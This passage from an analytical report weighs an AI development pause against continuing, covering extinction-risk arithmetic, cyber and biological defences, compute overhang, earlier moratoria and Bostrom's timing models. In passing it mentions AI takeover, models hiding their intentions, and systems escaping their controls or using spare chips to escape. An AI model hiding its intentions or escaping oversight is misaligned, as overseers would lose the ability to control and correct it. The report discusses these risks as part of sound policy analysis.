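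This example may describe AI better than the model with a sensible government does. Markets and governments are likely to spend too little on reducing extinction risk because much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations, according to a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026). Congress has also been slow to agree on AI laws, while AI models improve every few months.

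A freeze on frontier AI also differs from the stagnation in the model, where all technologies stop together, because work on vaccines, sensors and secure software would continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise this difference. They think supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. They also say their result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. Their paper is therefore a good argument against permanent technological stagnation but a much weaker one against halting AI.

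The length of the freeze matters too. Even a small constant hazard makes catastrophe certain if it lasts forever, but a freeze might last only 20 years. In the abstract of his original paper, Aschenbrenner wrote that faster growth raises the risk at first and improves humanity's chances only in the long run. According to the conference slides for the later paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

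### How much transition risk is worth taking

A simple example shows how large the transition risk can be before going on becomes more dangerous than stopping. All the inputs are invented. Suppose the world has a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year during a freeze. Over 50 years that adds up to 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%. Suppose also that more capable AI would immediately cut the yearly chance to 0.02%, but that building it carries a one-off risk, T. Going on is safer if

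(1 − T) × 0.9998^50 > 0.998^50

which is true when T is below about 8.6%. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, would prefer the freeze on these figures. Someone who thinks the transition risk is 2% would go on.

This threshold assumes that people do nothing to reduce the danger during the freeze. If they adapted well enough to halve the yearly chance every five years, the 50-year risk of the freeze would be only about 1.5%, and continuing to develop AI would be safer only if T were below about 0.5%. This comparison slightly favors the freeze, because people would presumably keep adapting with better AI too. If the 0.02% yearly chance also halved every five years, the threshold would be about 1.4%, still less than a sixth of the original figure.

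The example compares continued development with a freeze that lasts all 50 years. A shorter pause postpones the transition risk instead of avoiding it. If the constant danger is 0.2% a year, each year of waiting adds a little under 0.2 percentage points of risk. A one-year pause therefore makes people safer if the preparation it allows cuts the transition risk by more than that, for instance from 5% to 4.5%.

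*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how a company might use a pause when the danger is an irreversible loss of control over AI. Part of that danger is a state risk, which builds up over time, so slowing down adds to it. The rest is a transition risk, which comes from moving to more capable AI. Slowing down leaves this risk unchanged unless safety researchers use the time to learn something that protects later models. In the model, the company's computing power quadruples during a one-year pause. It can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote more of it to safety.

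In Gan's scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Delaying for up to a year and putting all the computing power into safety research first lowers that to 8%, if the research is productive enough. These figures are not forecasts, because the 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. But the model shows that T depends partly on what people choose, so a low estimate of today's misuse risk strengthens the case for waiting, if waiting helps.

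### Attack and defence in software

In cybersecurity, a model that finds a flaw helps whoever acts on it first. Defenders have some advantages, since they can examine their own source code, test a program before releasing it, and send one repair to every customer. A reader replying to Michael Dickens's essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that these advantages are already enough. Anthropic's Mythos model can exploit or fix many hidden flaws, and in this reader's view even a small head start lets defenders patch everything it can find. Another reader thinks defenders win in cybersecurity generally, except against attacks that trick people.

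Finding and repairing a software flaw protects only the people who install the repair. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disrupt hospitals across Britain.

AISI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, which is roughly how long defenders have. Suppose one company needs three months to find and repair the flaws that a new model exposes, and another needs a year. The first finishes before attackers can download an equally good model, but the second is exposed for five to eight months. If a much stronger model came out every six months, the slower company would be exposed for at least five months out of every six, whereas under a freeze it would go through only one such period.

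In software, stronger models mostly protect against attackers who have equally strong models, and a freeze would keep such models from everyone. Stronger AI would reduce the danger more permanently if it could rewrite old programs to remove whole classes of flaws, or install repairs without breaking anything. Even then, the gain over a freeze might be modest, since today's models could probably do some of this. The exception is attackers who don't depend on AI, such as skilled government hackers, because better defensive models would help against them even if nobody else's models improved.

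### Biological weapons

Dickens's essay responds to people who want superintelligence soon because it could save humanity from an engineered plague. He starts with the familiar problem that people can often get around an AI model's refusals, and that even if one company makes its model secure, a competitor probably won't. But he considers this a minor point, and his main argument would apply even if every model refused to help with weapons.

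Dickens argues that AI speeds up biology as a whole. He thinks that in 2026 even a leading scientist could not make an airborne disease that kills everyone, because humanity doesn't know enough. He expects people to learn how within a hundred years even without AI. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, they could know how by 2036. He sees no way to advance biology while keeping secret only the facts an attacker needs.

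Dickens then asks how superintelligence could remove the danger. As long as people can use advanced biology freely, some of them can misuse it. AI could rule this out only by controlling the science, perhaps by doing all of it without people. A government could control the AI instead, but the AI would then have to control everyone else. Dickens doesn't think people can both keep control of their future and rely on AI to make a biological attack impossible.

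The goals of biological safety and AI safety conflict. The dangerous period lasts from the time AI can accelerate biology until it is powerful enough to prevent misuse. Shortening that period means rushing to superintelligence, which leaves little time to ensure it is safe.

In the earlier example, a temporary rise in danger makes a large difference. Suppose stronger AI triples the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.6% for ten years before cutting it to 0.02%. Continuing development is then safer than a freeze at a constant 0.2% only if the transition risk is below about 3%, compared with 8.6% without the temporary rise. If people halve the yearly risk every five years during the freeze, continuing is more dangerous even with no transition risk.

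Dickens concedes to Trammell and Aschenbrenner that the biological risk in 2036 with AI might be no higher than in 2126 without it. If people are going to make the same discoveries anyway, speeding them up could reduce the time spent in danger. But he argues that governments would have much less time to recognise each risk and respond, which is also the problem with a safety policy on a fixed schedule. MacAskill has also become worried about such speed. The interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* describes the world as "completely unprepared" for it.

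Some of Dickens's readers dispute his premise that the present danger is close to zero. One guesses that a government with about $100 million could already make a world-ending pathogen and that none has wanted to. If so, waiting is more dangerous than he allows. Others reply that AI could also speed up the work of managing dangerous research, and that developers could steer it towards monitoring and other defences. The reader who suggests steering agrees that it probably wouldn't gain us unlimited time, but thinks it could gain a lot.

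Dickens's argument about control is also strongest against the hope that more capable AI could eliminate the risk. Continuing to develop AI could still make people safer if it reduced the risk enough, which doesn't require control over all of biology. Screening DNA orders, for example, leaves most biologists free to continue their work. Partial measures won't stop every attacker, but they can make an attack harder or limit how far a disease spreads.

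### Stronger models or more use of present ones

Several of the most promising biological defences depend little on AI. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that might kill germs in the air of occupied rooms. Because it works physically, it could protect against many diseases at once, including new ones, and an attacker would find it hard to design a germ that survives it. He also suggested constantly testing wastewater around the world for unfamiliar viruses and bacteria. Far-UVC was at a very early stage at the time, but testing wastewater mainly takes money and organisation.

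Vaccines are a more mixed case. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public, and testing and manufacturing took up most of the months before approval. More intelligent AI could have saved very little time on the design. It might help much more with diseases like HIV, for which decades of research have not produced a vaccine, or with a pathogen designed to evade existing vaccines.

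The table sets out what each defence mainly lacks and where stronger general models could make a difference. These are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Defence | What it mainly lacks | What stronger AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Time and staff to install repairs | Automatic repairs and safer replacements for old programs |
| Testing wastewater | Funding and laboratories | Better recognition of unfamiliar pathogens |
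| Cleaning indoor air | Safety tests, equipment and installation | Somewhat better designs |
| Screening DNA orders | Rules that cover every supplier | Better detection of disguised or newly designed sequences |
| Developing vaccines | Trials and manufacturing capacity | New approaches to difficult diseases |

People could make a great deal of progress on most of these defences with the AI they have. Specialised AI could do some of the rest, such as recognising dangerous DNA sequences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be "among our best tools" for defence against careless or malicious AI, but only if people point them "in the right direction". Companies and governments could begin to do that with today's models, and they would still have to do it with stronger ones.

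A freeze would give people time to prepare, but they may not use it. One of Dickens's readers notes that even after COVID, most of the needed investment in air filtering and sewage monitoring hasn't happened, and argues that America is now worse prepared for a pandemic than before. If a freeze led to similar neglect, the danger would fall slowly or not at all, and the 8.6% threshold in the example would be closer to the truth than the lower ones. Stronger AI might then help by making protection so cheap that even reluctant governments would pay for it, although those governments would also have to control the new risks from stronger AI.

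## Whether a halt would delay the benefits or lose them

A halt would lose AI's benefits permanently only if it never ended, so premise 4 depends on how likely people are to resume development and whether resuming gets harder the longer they wait. Even a halt that ended on time could do harm if AI then advanced in a sudden jump.

### How a temporary halt could become permanent

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold advanced AI back by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He described three ways this could happen. Lawmakers could ban it openly, out of fear like that of human cloning. They could extend a short pause, as Germany did with nuclear power in 2011. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that the rules worked like a ban. Barnett's example is American nuclear power, which is legal but has hardly grown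 since 1990.

Barnett expects a temporary pause to continue by default. Like Decker, he doubts that anyone could prove an AI system isn't hiding its intentions, so a government that demanded proof might wait for decades. People with other motives, such as workers afraid of losing their jobs, might also defend the pause once it began. Some people who want a pause for safety reasons would like it to last. One plan that Alexander describes would use the time to "fortify" the pause so that it could continue indefinitely.

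In a November 2026 interview with the investment firm a16z, Bostrom said that temporary restraints on AI could become entrenched, though he called this far-fetched. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on an earlier interview, he thinks there is now a small chance that AI as capable as people will never be built, and that this would be tragic. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), his formal model of when to build superintelligence, includes a warning about pauses "ossifying into permanent relinquishment".

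Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% includes a halt that ends after 15 years, so it is not an estimate of permanent loss. He discusses a permanent ban separately and doesn't find it particularly plausible. Such a ban would probably require a stable world government whose citizens came, over centuries, to think of technological stasis as natural.

Barnett thinks a long ban would need such a government because AI keeps getting cheaper to build. In 2023 he estimated that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million at the time. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement caps training at the same 10^24 FLOP, so if he is right, the cap would have to come down over time. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, they could be back at the old price in about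 a decade. To enforce the ban, governments would then have to watch small computers and ordinary research all over the world, which Barnett fears would require a global police state.

One of Barnett's readers replied that governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. In that case the benefits would only be delayed. Barnett's point about enforcement is therefore a good reason to fear an attempt at a permanent ban, but it also makes permanent loss of the benefits less likely. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but also that humanity won't have that option, because actual efforts at restraint will be too imperfect.

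### Whether investors would come back

A halt might also last because nobody would fund further progress. wolajacy expects a pause to bring on an "AI winter" and cites a chart in which AI's seemingly exponential progress disappears once investment is taken into account. wolajacy also points to how easily the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, frightened the markets. The chart supports the claim that investment drives progress, but it can't show that investors would stay away after a pause.

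AI funding fell in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, after the technology disappointed its funders, and it recovered both times. If a pause caused another of these "AI winters", the industry would start from a better position, because companies could keep selling their existing models and investors could see that customers wanted them. But investors might reasonably demand higher returns from an industry that governments had stopped once and could stop again.

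wolajacy accepts that better chips would still drive progress during a winter. The benefits would then be long delayed but not permanently lost. Suppose that without the winter, investors would have paid for 100 times as much computing power. If the price of computing power halves every two to three years, an unchanged budget will buy that much after 13 to 20 years. The wait could be longer if chipmakers lost their best customers and improved their products more slowly, or shorter if researchers found better ways to train models.

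A company can also pause without laying off its researchers. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which they move to safety work and products, and training resumes if the pause doesn't persuade others to stop. Lifland proposes something similar for the United States, which would stop AI research at once, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and restart as slowly as it safely could if China insisted on racing. Both conditions for restarting apply if rivals refuse to stop. If rivals agreed, governments would need another rule for when to restart.

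### What happened to earlier moratoria

Grace expects people to remember a technology as good as AI's supporters believe it to be. She adds that those who fear AI development would never restart seem to assume that people today can make this decision much better than people in the future. If they can't, she sees little reason to make a huge sacrifice to stop future people from deciding. She admits that she may be missing something. Earlier halts, several of which Barnett lists, only partly support her view.

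| Halt | What stopped | Planned end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | All tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | One year at first, during treaty talks | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961. A 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Some experiments that combine genes from different organisms | After a conference on safety | Most work went ahead from 1975 under safety rules |
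| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | Construction | When the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste | Still in force in 2025 |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | American funding for work that could make certain viruses more dangerous | After a policy review | Lifted in December 2017 |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | The oldest reactors | Three months | Parliament voted to close every reactor. The last three shut in April 2023 |

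The DNA moratorium is the most encouraging case. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria resistance to new antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could proceed if laboratories took precautions that matched the danger. The American government issued rules in 1976 and later relaxed them. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a drug in 1982. The halt could have delayed that drug by a few months at most.

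That halt was easy to end, however. The researchers had stopped voluntarily, wanted to get back to work, and had already scheduled a meeting to decide whether to resume. Their experiments were cheap, so they didn't need to win back investors. A government that halted AI would be dealing with an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars, and with many voters who would be glad for the halt to continue.

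A temporary halt can quickly become permanent, as happened with nuclear power in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government took the oldest reactors offline for three months, and before the end of the summer the country had a law to close all its reactors. The wish to abandon nuclear power predated the pause. An earlier government had already legislated a gradual exit, which Merkel's had postponed only months before the accident. Temporary halts are most likely to become permanent where a strong political movement already wants that, so people who want only a pause have reason to be careful about their allies.

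California's law is closer to the AI proposals because it makes the end depend on a condition rather than a date. Nobody met that condition in almost half a century. Wisconsin passed a similar law in 1983 and repealed it in 2016, although the country still had no permanent store for nuclear waste. The draft agreement requires experts to agree on how to make superintelligence safe before the halt ends. The world might likewise wait decades for that agreement, or a later government might lose patience and restart without it.

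These nuclear cases are a problem for Grace's argument. People knew that reactors make electricity, but kept them switched off because they feared nuclear power and had other sources of energy. AI's most valuable promised benefits may have no such substitute. Patients with an incurable disease can't get the cure from a different industry, so they would have a strong reason to campaign for a restart. The bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of future children, which Barnett also cites, have lasted partly because few people would gain from lifting them.

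No single country's ban ended nuclear power worldwide. China kept building reactors while Germany closed its own. The nuclear testing moratorium, which Barnett counts among the halts that turned into indefinite bans, broke down completely before the treaty replaced it. After the treaty, governments kept developing nuclear weapons by testing them underground. AI's benefits would be lost everywhere only if every country able to build it kept a permanent ban.

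Whether a halt would ever end depends heavily on how the chance of lifting it changes over time. If governments have a constant 5% chance each year of lifting it, the chance that it is still in force is under 8% after 50 years and under 1% after a century. On these figures Grace is right, because even a small yearly chance of restarting makes an eventual restart nearly certain. But if that chance starts at 5% and halves every ten years, as researchers retire, companies close and the public gets used to the ban, there is almost a 50% chance that nobody ever lifts it.

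German nuclear power fits the second pattern because each dismantled reactor makes a return more expensive. AI probably fits it less well. Researchers would lose some expertise, but published methods and model weights would survive, and training costs would keep falling unless the halt also stopped progress in chips. A halt of ten or twenty years is easy to imagine, especially if its end depends on a vague condition. A permanent halt would need something that kept making a restart less likely even as the technology got cheaper.

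### How a compute overhang builds up

If AI development does restart, capability might rise suddenly because of the compute overhang that Patel warned about. The overhang builds up when a halt stops companies from training stronger models but not from acquiring the means to train them. Chip factories keep running and companies keep buying chips, perhaps to serve more users with existing models. Researchers may also find methods that get more out of each chip. The gap between the best existing model and the best model someone could train therefore grows every month. When the ban ends, a company can use everything it has gathered in one training run, and capability may rise within months by as much as it would otherwise have risen over several years.

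The size of the jump depends on what else the halt stops. Suppose the halt lasts three years and the stock of chips would double each year. Suppose also that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given capability level by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The table shows the increase in the effective computing power a company could use at the restart.

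| | Research on methods continues | Research on methods stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock keeps growing | 216 times | 8 times |
| Chip stock stays fixed | 27 times | No increase |

Without a halt, the same 216-fold increase would be spread over three years. The models released along the way would help with safety, because researchers could study them and governments could react to them. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that time is most valuable when AI is close to being very dangerous, and a jump would leave less time at that stage.

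The figures in the table are upper limits. AI Impacts describes two simple scenarios for a restart. In one, companies immediately catch up to where they would have been. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a three-year halt makes everything three years late. It expects the outcome to fall between the two. Companies that had skipped several generations of models would have missed what they learn from each training run about doing a larger one, as well as the revenue and research help that stronger models provide. Research on methods would also slow down if nobody could test ideas at full scale.

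*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds few examples of such a jump. Land speed records showed a partial one, but the gain didn't last. The American navy may have had something similar between the world wars, although the navies of the other great powers did not. This is somewhat reassuring, but AI could be an exception. When people stop developing a technology, they usually also stop making the specialised equipment for it. A freeze that allowed existing models would give companies good reason to keep buying chips, and many of those chips could later train new models.

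A long halt would also leave more chips to run a dangerous new model on once it was trained, or for the model to escape to. A reader of the AI Impacts article estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but needs only about eight to run it. At that ratio, the training chips could run more than 1,000 copies.

Much depends on how the halt ends. AI Impacts advises governments to decide in advance what will follow a ceiling on training, and suggests raising it gradually or replacing it with safety checks on each run. If a government doubled the ceiling every six months, companies would take a year and a half to make use of an eightfold increase in chips. The sudden jump happens when the halt expires overnight, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a rival and drops it. AI Impacts also notes that overhang is not a problem for policies that make computing power more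 expensive, because companies then have less of that power to save up.

Barnett worries that the overhang could prolong a halt. Governments would delay lifting the ban because it might cause a dangerous jump, and the longer they waited, the larger the jump would become. This loop is plausible if chips keep accumulating, but it is hard to reconcile with wolajacy's winter, because companies would not be filling data centres with new chips if investors had fled. Opponents of a halt can fear either outcome, but they should not give both full weight.

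### Patel's objection and the chip limit

Patel thinks pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely. Tech Times UK reported that he doubted the world could easily sustain a global pause and expected computing power to build up during one. If the pause collapsed after a few years, AI capable of improving itself could then arrive in a world with far more hardware. The pause would also have used up a chance to pause later, when he thinks the time would be better spent.

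A halt can also limit chips, as the draft international agreement and the data-centre bill both would. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the increase in the example would fall from 216-fold to 27-fold. The remaining increase would come from better methods, so a chip limit fully answers Patel only if research slows down too. Alternatively, a government could keep lowering the limit on training as methods improved, as Carlsmith suggests.

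Research is harder to police than chips, so secret projects could change who leads when the halt ends. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects research to slow during a pause, so catching up may take longer, but AI that does research could speed it up again. He concludes that a large coalition could probably maintain a halt for at least a few years, but that a halt lasting decades might well fail.

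In November, Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) offered one answer to his question "Pause to do what?" Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues as a private citizen that the companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving itself, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down. His pause would stop the research that a chip limit would allow. It also has a purpose, and outsiders could try to break in to check, at least roughly, whether it should end.

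A limit on chips would slow the spread of today's models. It would also take away much of the chipmakers' business, and with it some of the money that would pay for a restart. A government that wanted to avoid both an AI winter and a sudden jump in capabilities could let companies build new data centres for existing models, provided that inspectors could tell whether the chips inside were being used to train new ones.

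## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

Even a halt that ended on schedule would let people die whom better AI might have saved. According to Premise 5, the new dangers of continuing are smaller than benefits like saving those lives. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the harm of waiting in a 2023 essay, *The Costs of Caution*. About 150,000 people die every day, nearly all of them from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent. Piper imagined AI adding hundreds of millions of researchers, each better than the best humans, to the tens of thousands now working in biomedicine. A cure for cancer that might otherwise arrive in 2200 could then come within years.

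She was responding to a Twitter user who had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of people with terminal illnesses. Her own grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than another few years. She still wanted AI to advance more slowly, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. One reader, who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, agreed with her.

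Piper didn't say how much risk would be acceptable or how long a delay would be worthwhile. Bostrom tries to calculate both in his timing paper, published in February 2026.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

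His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never doing so. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

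(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Replying to a critic, he denied that this makes a 97% risk acceptable. The figure means only that, under these assumptions, a launch at any lower risk would increase life expectancy. It doesn't account for who gets the extra years or whether people value their tenth century as much as their first. He added that even his fuller models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

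The threshold depends heavily on how much life superintelligence would add. If it raised the average from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. If it added only two years, the acceptable risk would be less than 5%. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate the medical benefits could therefore accept the reasoning and still consider the risk too high.

A permanent freeze does badly, though, even if the benefits of superintelligence are fairly modest. Suppose superintelligence would add ten years to the average life and carried a 10% risk of killing everyone. Going ahead would give people 45 more years on average, compared with 40 under the freeze.

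### The cost of one year

A temporary pause is a third option, besides building more advanced AI now or never building it. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's eight billion people. If a one-year delay makes the cures arrive a year later, it lowers the average person's chance of living to see them by about 0.7 percentage points. On this view, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than roughly 0.7 percentage points.

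More exactly, if the risk is p now and would be p′ after a year, waiting gives more people a long life when

0.993 × (1 − p′) > 1 − p

At a starting risk of 20%, the required cut is a little under 0.6 percentage points, because some of the people who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Any yearly danger from existing technology raises the required cut by about the size of that danger, so the 0.2% in the earlier example would add about 0.2 points.

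Suppose a two-year pause would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 16%. About 110 million people would die of other causes during those two years, but the expected death toll from a catastrophe would fall by about 320 million. If a third year lowered the risk by only another 0.2 points, it would save about 16 million expected lives while another 55 million people died. In that case, the pause should end after two years. Under a permanent freeze, 55 million people would keep dying each year until everyone now alive had died without the cures.

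These figures assume that superintelligence could prevent every death. If it could prevent only some, fewer people would die because of a delay, and a smaller cut in risk would justify waiting.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model looks for the delay that gives people the longest expected lives. The risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction, g, each year as safety research advances, so after t years it is p₀(1 − g)^t. People face a constant 2.5% yearly death rate until the launch, which gives them an average of 40 years. Expected remaining life is then

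E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × [1 − p₀(1 − g)^t] × 1,400

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The table gives the best delay for several starting points. The last column applies discounting and also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good and that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before.

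| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | With 3% discounting | With all adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 7.5 months | 4 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
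| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 93 years | 46 years |
| 99% | 0% | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |

The paper gives 14.3 years where this report gives 31. The paper's figure appears to be an error, which a reader of Bostrom's online version found by rebuilding the model.

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate speed. If safety research makes almost no progress, waiting achieves little, and if it progresses very fast, a short delay is enough. In the basic model, if the risk falls each year by 10% of its current level, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by almost two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year and lose their chance of a long life.

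Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further away it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, so there is less reason to risk catastrophe for them. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. But the prospect of a better life favors launching sooner, because each year of delay postpones a larger benefit.

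Even the fully adjusted model allows a launch at alarming levels of risk. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the launch comes after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%.

The constant 2.5% death rate also overstates how many people would die in the first years of a delay. It gives the right average lifespan, but most people are young and won't die for decades, so the actual yearly rate is less than a third of that. If the basic formula uses 0.7% instead, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 12 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. But even without counting future generations, the case for a pause of several years is stronger than the table suggests.

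### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Bostrom's most detailed model divides the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody yet has a system capable of full superintelligence, and safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. In the second, developers have such a system but haven't deployed it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest at the start of the second phase, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. After a year or so, they would have solved the easiest problems, and progress would slow.

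In one scenario, the AI system is five years away, and the risk of catastrophe from launching it falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for the next year. If an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk, the best pause once the system exists is 3.6 months. The best pause rises to 1.3 years if that risk is 50%, and to about three years if it is 80%.

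Getting there faster would often be worthwhile if developers could do it. In the 20% case, they would ideally skip the five-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Launch would come four years sooner, but the risk of catastrophe would be about 10% instead of 8%.

Safety tests would improve on a fixed delay. In the same scenario, if developers began with no idea how dangerous their system was, tests would lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to three, because developers would hold back systems that kept failing. The average risk at launch would fall from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, tests would shorten the average pause by about two years, because developers could launch systems that seemed safe sooner.

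Bostrom therefore objects more to stopping too early than to stopping at all. A freeze at today's level would probably fall in his first phase, when delay adds less safety. But if AI used for research is already close to the capability he has in mind, a pause in December 2026 might come near the point where he thinks it would do the most good. He also says a pause could prolong the world's exposure to dangerous applications of existing AI, which more advanced AI might have reduced. That is close to premises 2 and 3, but he presents it as one possible drawback among many.

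One serious practical problem with the plan is that the model places all the risk from AI at launch. A much stronger system could escape its controls during the pause, as some of today's systems have, before anyone deployed it.

The second problem is whether developers would pause when the time came. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is only a few months. A pause of more than a year would need rivals to cooperate, and he thinks the United States and China might agree to stop large training runs for a limited time. If they didn't, developers who had raced to the capability would have lost time for safety research without getting the pause meant to make up for it.

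### Future generations

Bostrom's own 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* is one of the best-known arguments for accepting long delays. It estimates how many people could live if humanity spread through space. According to Barnett's summary, the future could hold far more than 10^23 lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10^15 expected lives, more than 100,000 times the number of people alive today. On this view, almost any delay that makes extinction less likely is worth the deaths it causes.

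This supports a long pause much more than a permanent freeze. A world that never developed its technology further would probably not spread through space, so it would also lose most of those future lives.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, known for his work on preventing human extinction, mostly favoured rushing towards superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic, and argues that Bostrom can always deny recommending haste by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to study that view first, since policymakers might act on the results.

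In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated moral view. He also thinks governments act more as if they served existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics answered that people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still consider extinction far worse than everyone dying of old age.

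Even a little concern for later generations changes the results. The reader who rebuilt the model supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect everyone who might live after them. With a 20% risk of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%, and their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008. That loss looks small mainly because the model predicts such long lives. Under the same assumption, every delay in the basic model grew by at least four years.

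### Consent and who gains

Häggström also objects that nobody has agreed to take this risk and that the paper ignores consent. He expects most people to reject outright a gamble between living to 1,000 and dying in an AI catastrophe. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom answers that describing the trade-offs can help people choose, regardless of who should decide. That is true, but it doesn't give companies permission to decide for everyone. A long halt also raises a consent problem, because some dying patients might want AI development to continue despite the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families and countries in such danger for a possible cure.

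Consent is especially difficult because people would gain different amounts. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less time left or less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay. His argument depends on the benefits reaching those people in time. If new treatments still needed years of human trials, a patient with two years to live might gain nothing from an earlier launch.

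His models also give everyone the same long life. Suppose only one person in ten got the extra centuries, while everyone else kept their ordinary 40 years. The average would still rise to 176 years, so a risk of up to 77% would be acceptable under the simple model. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without living any longer. This concern is realistic, since the hepatitis C drugs still don't reach most patients.

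The reader who rebuilt the model also objected to how it treats death. According to a footnote, the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple calculation therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find it monstrous to kill 97% of people for that purpose. The reader added that the 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

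Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a risky technology to proceed, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Those are good reasons to distinguish the two deals, and also reasons why life expectancy alone can't settle whether the first is acceptable.

### Other ways to save the same patients

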